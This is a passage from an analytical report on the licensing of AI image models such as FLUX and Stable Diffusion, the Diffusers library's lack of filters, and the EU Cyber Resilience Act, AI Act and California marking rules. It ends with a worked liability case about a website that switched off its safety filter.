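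### Licences that require a filter

Black Forest Labs sets stricter terms for its FLUX image models than OpenRAIL does. One of the company's founders is Patrick Esser, who merged the original Stable Diffusion filter in 2022. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users to maintain a filter against unlawful or infringing content, or to make sure that pictures "undergo review" for such content before anyone distributes or displays them. Users must also label the pictures as AI-generated where the law requires it. Any breach ends the licence automatically, whereas the 2022 Stable Diffusion licence is irrevocable and has no termination clause.

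Paying customers have the same choice between a filter and a review. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised in August, let the company require controls that it supplies or endorses. They also require customers to report how many images they generate, so the company knows who its customers are.

The filter requirement doesn't cover every FLUX model. Black Forest Labs released the smallest FLUX.2 models, with 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, and only encourages filters for them. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes its lightweight models as the ones likely to spread most widely on people's own computers. Some of the models that ordinary people are most likely to run therefore have no filter requirement.

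The terms also keep changing. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released a newer model under another licence, the "FLUX Kommunity License", according to its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Developers who upgrade have to read the terms again. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that the model can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so the company has no practical way to see what most users do with it.

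### When the library doesn't supply the filter

The FLUX.2 licence requires a filter or a review, but the Diffusers pipeline for FLUX.2 provides neither. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Flux2*, lists five components, none of which is a filter. The sample code loads the model, generates a picture and saves it to disk. The page doesn't mention the filter requirement.

A hobbyist who copies this code probably complies with the model's licence without intending to, because looking at each picture before sending it to anyone could count as a review. A website that automatically shows customers their pictures breaks the licence, even if its developer followed the library's documentation exactly.

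Black Forest Labs publishes filters in its own repository. For an earlier model, it told Diffusers users to install that repository and add about ten lines of code after the generation step. The licence makes the website responsible for the missing step. Black Forest Labs doesn't promise commercial customers that the model will work with their filters, and they must pay for any changes needed to make it work. They must also indemnify the company, covering its costs if someone sues it because they had no filter.

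The FLUX.2 licence doesn't oblige the library's maintainers to add a filter, since they supply code and the licence binds people who use or share the model. The maintainers may also be sharing the model, though, because the sample code on its information page downloads a compressed copy from an account named diffusers. Whoever publishes that copy has to follow the licence, but they would only have to pass on the licence and the required notice, and filter their own use.

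Black Forest Labs says on the model's information page, reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, that it may contact known deployers at random to check that they have a filter or a review process. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training models, offers an exact copy of the weights that people can download without clicking to accept the terms, which the official page requires. The licence allows this if the copy includes the licence text and the notice. But somebody who never clicked "accept" has a better argument that no contract exists, so by allowing redistribution Black Forest Labs has weakened the claim it would probably need in court.

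With little effort, the Diffusers maintainers could add a sentence to the documentation saying that the model's licence requires a filter or a review, with a link to the filters. They could also add an optional place for a filter in the pipeline, as the first Stable Diffusion pipeline had. These changes would help developers who have read only the library's documentation, though they would not stop someone intent on abuse.

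### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers, including companies that sell software, have the heaviest duties. They must supply products with secure default settings, repair vulnerabilities, and check the open-source components they use in their products. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it writes.

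The Act has a lighter category for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The foundation behind PyTorch seems to fit. Stewards must:

- write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that covers how the project handles vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market
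- report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that the steward takes part in development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development

Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

The Act poses little legal risk to individual maintainers. Only an organisation can be a steward, and the Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for. Somebody who publishes a library alone and makes no money from it isn't a manufacturer either. Hugging Face's position is less clear. It gives Diffusers away, which suggests it is a steward, but it also runs a business around its libraries. Whether it counts as a steward or a manufacturer depends on whether it supplies a given product commercially.

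Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. On the Act's wording, stewards don't have to report until December 2027, when the article that extends reporting to them begins to apply. Ultralytics sells licences for its software, so it would now probably have to report an attack like the one it suffered within 24 hours of learning of it.

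The Act's requirements concern cybersecurity. They cover the flaws that let a file run code despite PyTorch's restricted mode, and the lines in vLLM that ignored the administrator's setting. A company that sells a product that opens strangers' model files with `weights_only=False` may have trouble showing that its defaults are secure. But a missing image filter isn't a vulnerability, so the Act doesn't require anyone to add one.

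### The AI Act and the marking of pictures

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with what AI systems do, but it exempts those released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or have to meet its transparency rules. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. A general library such as Diffusers isn't high-risk by itself, though somebody could build a high-risk system with it.

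The publishers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. Open-source publishers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation required of others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission excluded licences limited to non-commercial use from this exemption, but left some room for proportionate safety restrictions. The FLUX.2 licence therefore doesn't qualify. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates how open models are, also lists it as not approved by the Open Source Initiative.

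Open-source publishers lose the exemption if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a very high threshold. They must then assess and reduce serious risks, which may include adding filters or training the model to refuse. This duty falls on the model's publisher, not on a library that can run the model.

The transparency rules require providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and open-source systems are not exempt. The original start date was 2 August 2026, although amendments give some existing systems more time. The marking rule is intended to require safeguards such as Chatterbox's inaudible watermark. A company that removed the watermark and offered the speech model to the public would need another way of marking the generated speech.

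California's AI Transparency Act is similar and works partly through licences. A company whose generative system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in the system's output. If it licenses the system to others, the contract must require them to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If a licensee removes that ability, Henderson and Lemley explain, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Their doubts apply here too, because the duty relies on contracts that may not bind whoever has the weights. Under a later amendment, from January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that lacks the required marks, which could affect Hugging Face and GitHub directly.

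| Law | Main dates | Safe loading of files | Filters on harmful output | Marks on generated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' reports since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | General-purpose models since August 2025, marking from August 2026 with some later dates | For high-risk systems and the most powerful models | Possibly, for the most powerful models | Yes |
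| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026, hosting sites from January 2027 | No | No | Yes |

A mark that identifies a picture as artificial doesn't stop anyone from making it. Proof that a machine made a fake sexual picture is some help to the woman shown in it, but the picture still humiliates her.

An amendment to the AI Act comes closer to requiring a filter. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to ban systems that make sexual pictures of identifiable people without their consent, except those whose safety measures effectively prevent this. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on such a ban in May. If the law includes such an exception, a company's right to offer an image generator in the EU could depend on having a working filter.

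### A website that switched off its filter

Suppose a small company runs a website that restyles holiday photographs, using Stable Diffusion in Diffusers. Customers complain that some pictures come back as black rectangles, so a developer sets `safety_checker=None`. A customer then uploads a colleague's photograph, makes a sexual picture of her and posts it online.

The customer is the easiest to hold responsible. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing such pictures a crime by June 2027, and some already have. The customer has also used the model for a purpose its licence forbids, but few people would rely on the licence when they can go to the police.

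The company that runs the website had the most control over what happened. It could have kept the filter, replaced it with a better one, sent flagged pictures to a person for review, or refused to make nude pictures from uploaded photographs. The model's licence let the company switch the filter off, but required it to bind its customers to the restrictions on use. If its terms of service left out those restrictions, the company has broken the licence.

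The colleague has a stronger complaint than the licensor. She could argue that the company was negligent, and Diffusers' warning in the developer's log file would help her. The warning didn't prevent the harm, but it makes it difficult for the company to claim ignorance of the risk. Whether she would win depends on the country, and courts have little experience with such cases.

Before the release, the model's licensor could have removed sexual pictures from the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2, or trained the model to resist producing abusive ones. Black Forest Labs reports that such training cut the rate at which its models produced abusive sexual images by 77 to 98 per cent. An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests with nearly 4,000 prompts, though it didn't try retraining the models to undo the protection.

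The licensor could also have required a filter. Had the website used FLUX.2, it would have broken the licence by showing customers unreviewed pictures, and Black Forest Labs could have ordered it to stop. But the clause would have protected the colleague only if Black Forest Labs chose to enforce it, because the FLUX licence gives no rights to outsiders. The indemnity wouldn't have helped her either, since it protects Black Forest Labs from the cost of her lawsuit.

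If the library's maintainers had refused to add the opt-out, the developer would have deleted a few lines of code to get the same result. The maintainers are very unlikely to be liable. The Apache licence protects them against claims from the website. The colleague isn't bound by that licence, but she would have to persuade a court that the maintainers owed her a duty of care, and that their setting caused the harm even though a professional developer had deliberately used it against their advice. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help her, because nobody exploited a vulnerability.

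If she did have a claim over the library, she would probably bring it against Hugging Face. Employers are generally liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, and they have more money than a maintainer. Unlike a maintainer, the company can also pay for a better filter, require users to accept terms before they can access a model, or remove the model from its site.

New EU rules on defective products apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. They exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which gives Hugging Face a good defence for a free library. The website is a business, so it does not have this defence, even if the fault lies in a free component it chose. No court has yet decided whether an image generator without a filter is defective.

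The colleague's case would be weaker if the website had used SDXL, because its pipeline gives no warning about filters and she would need other proof that the company knew the risk. If the customer had run the model at home, the colleague would have no website to sue. The licensor could still accuse the customer of breaking the licence if it found out who they were.
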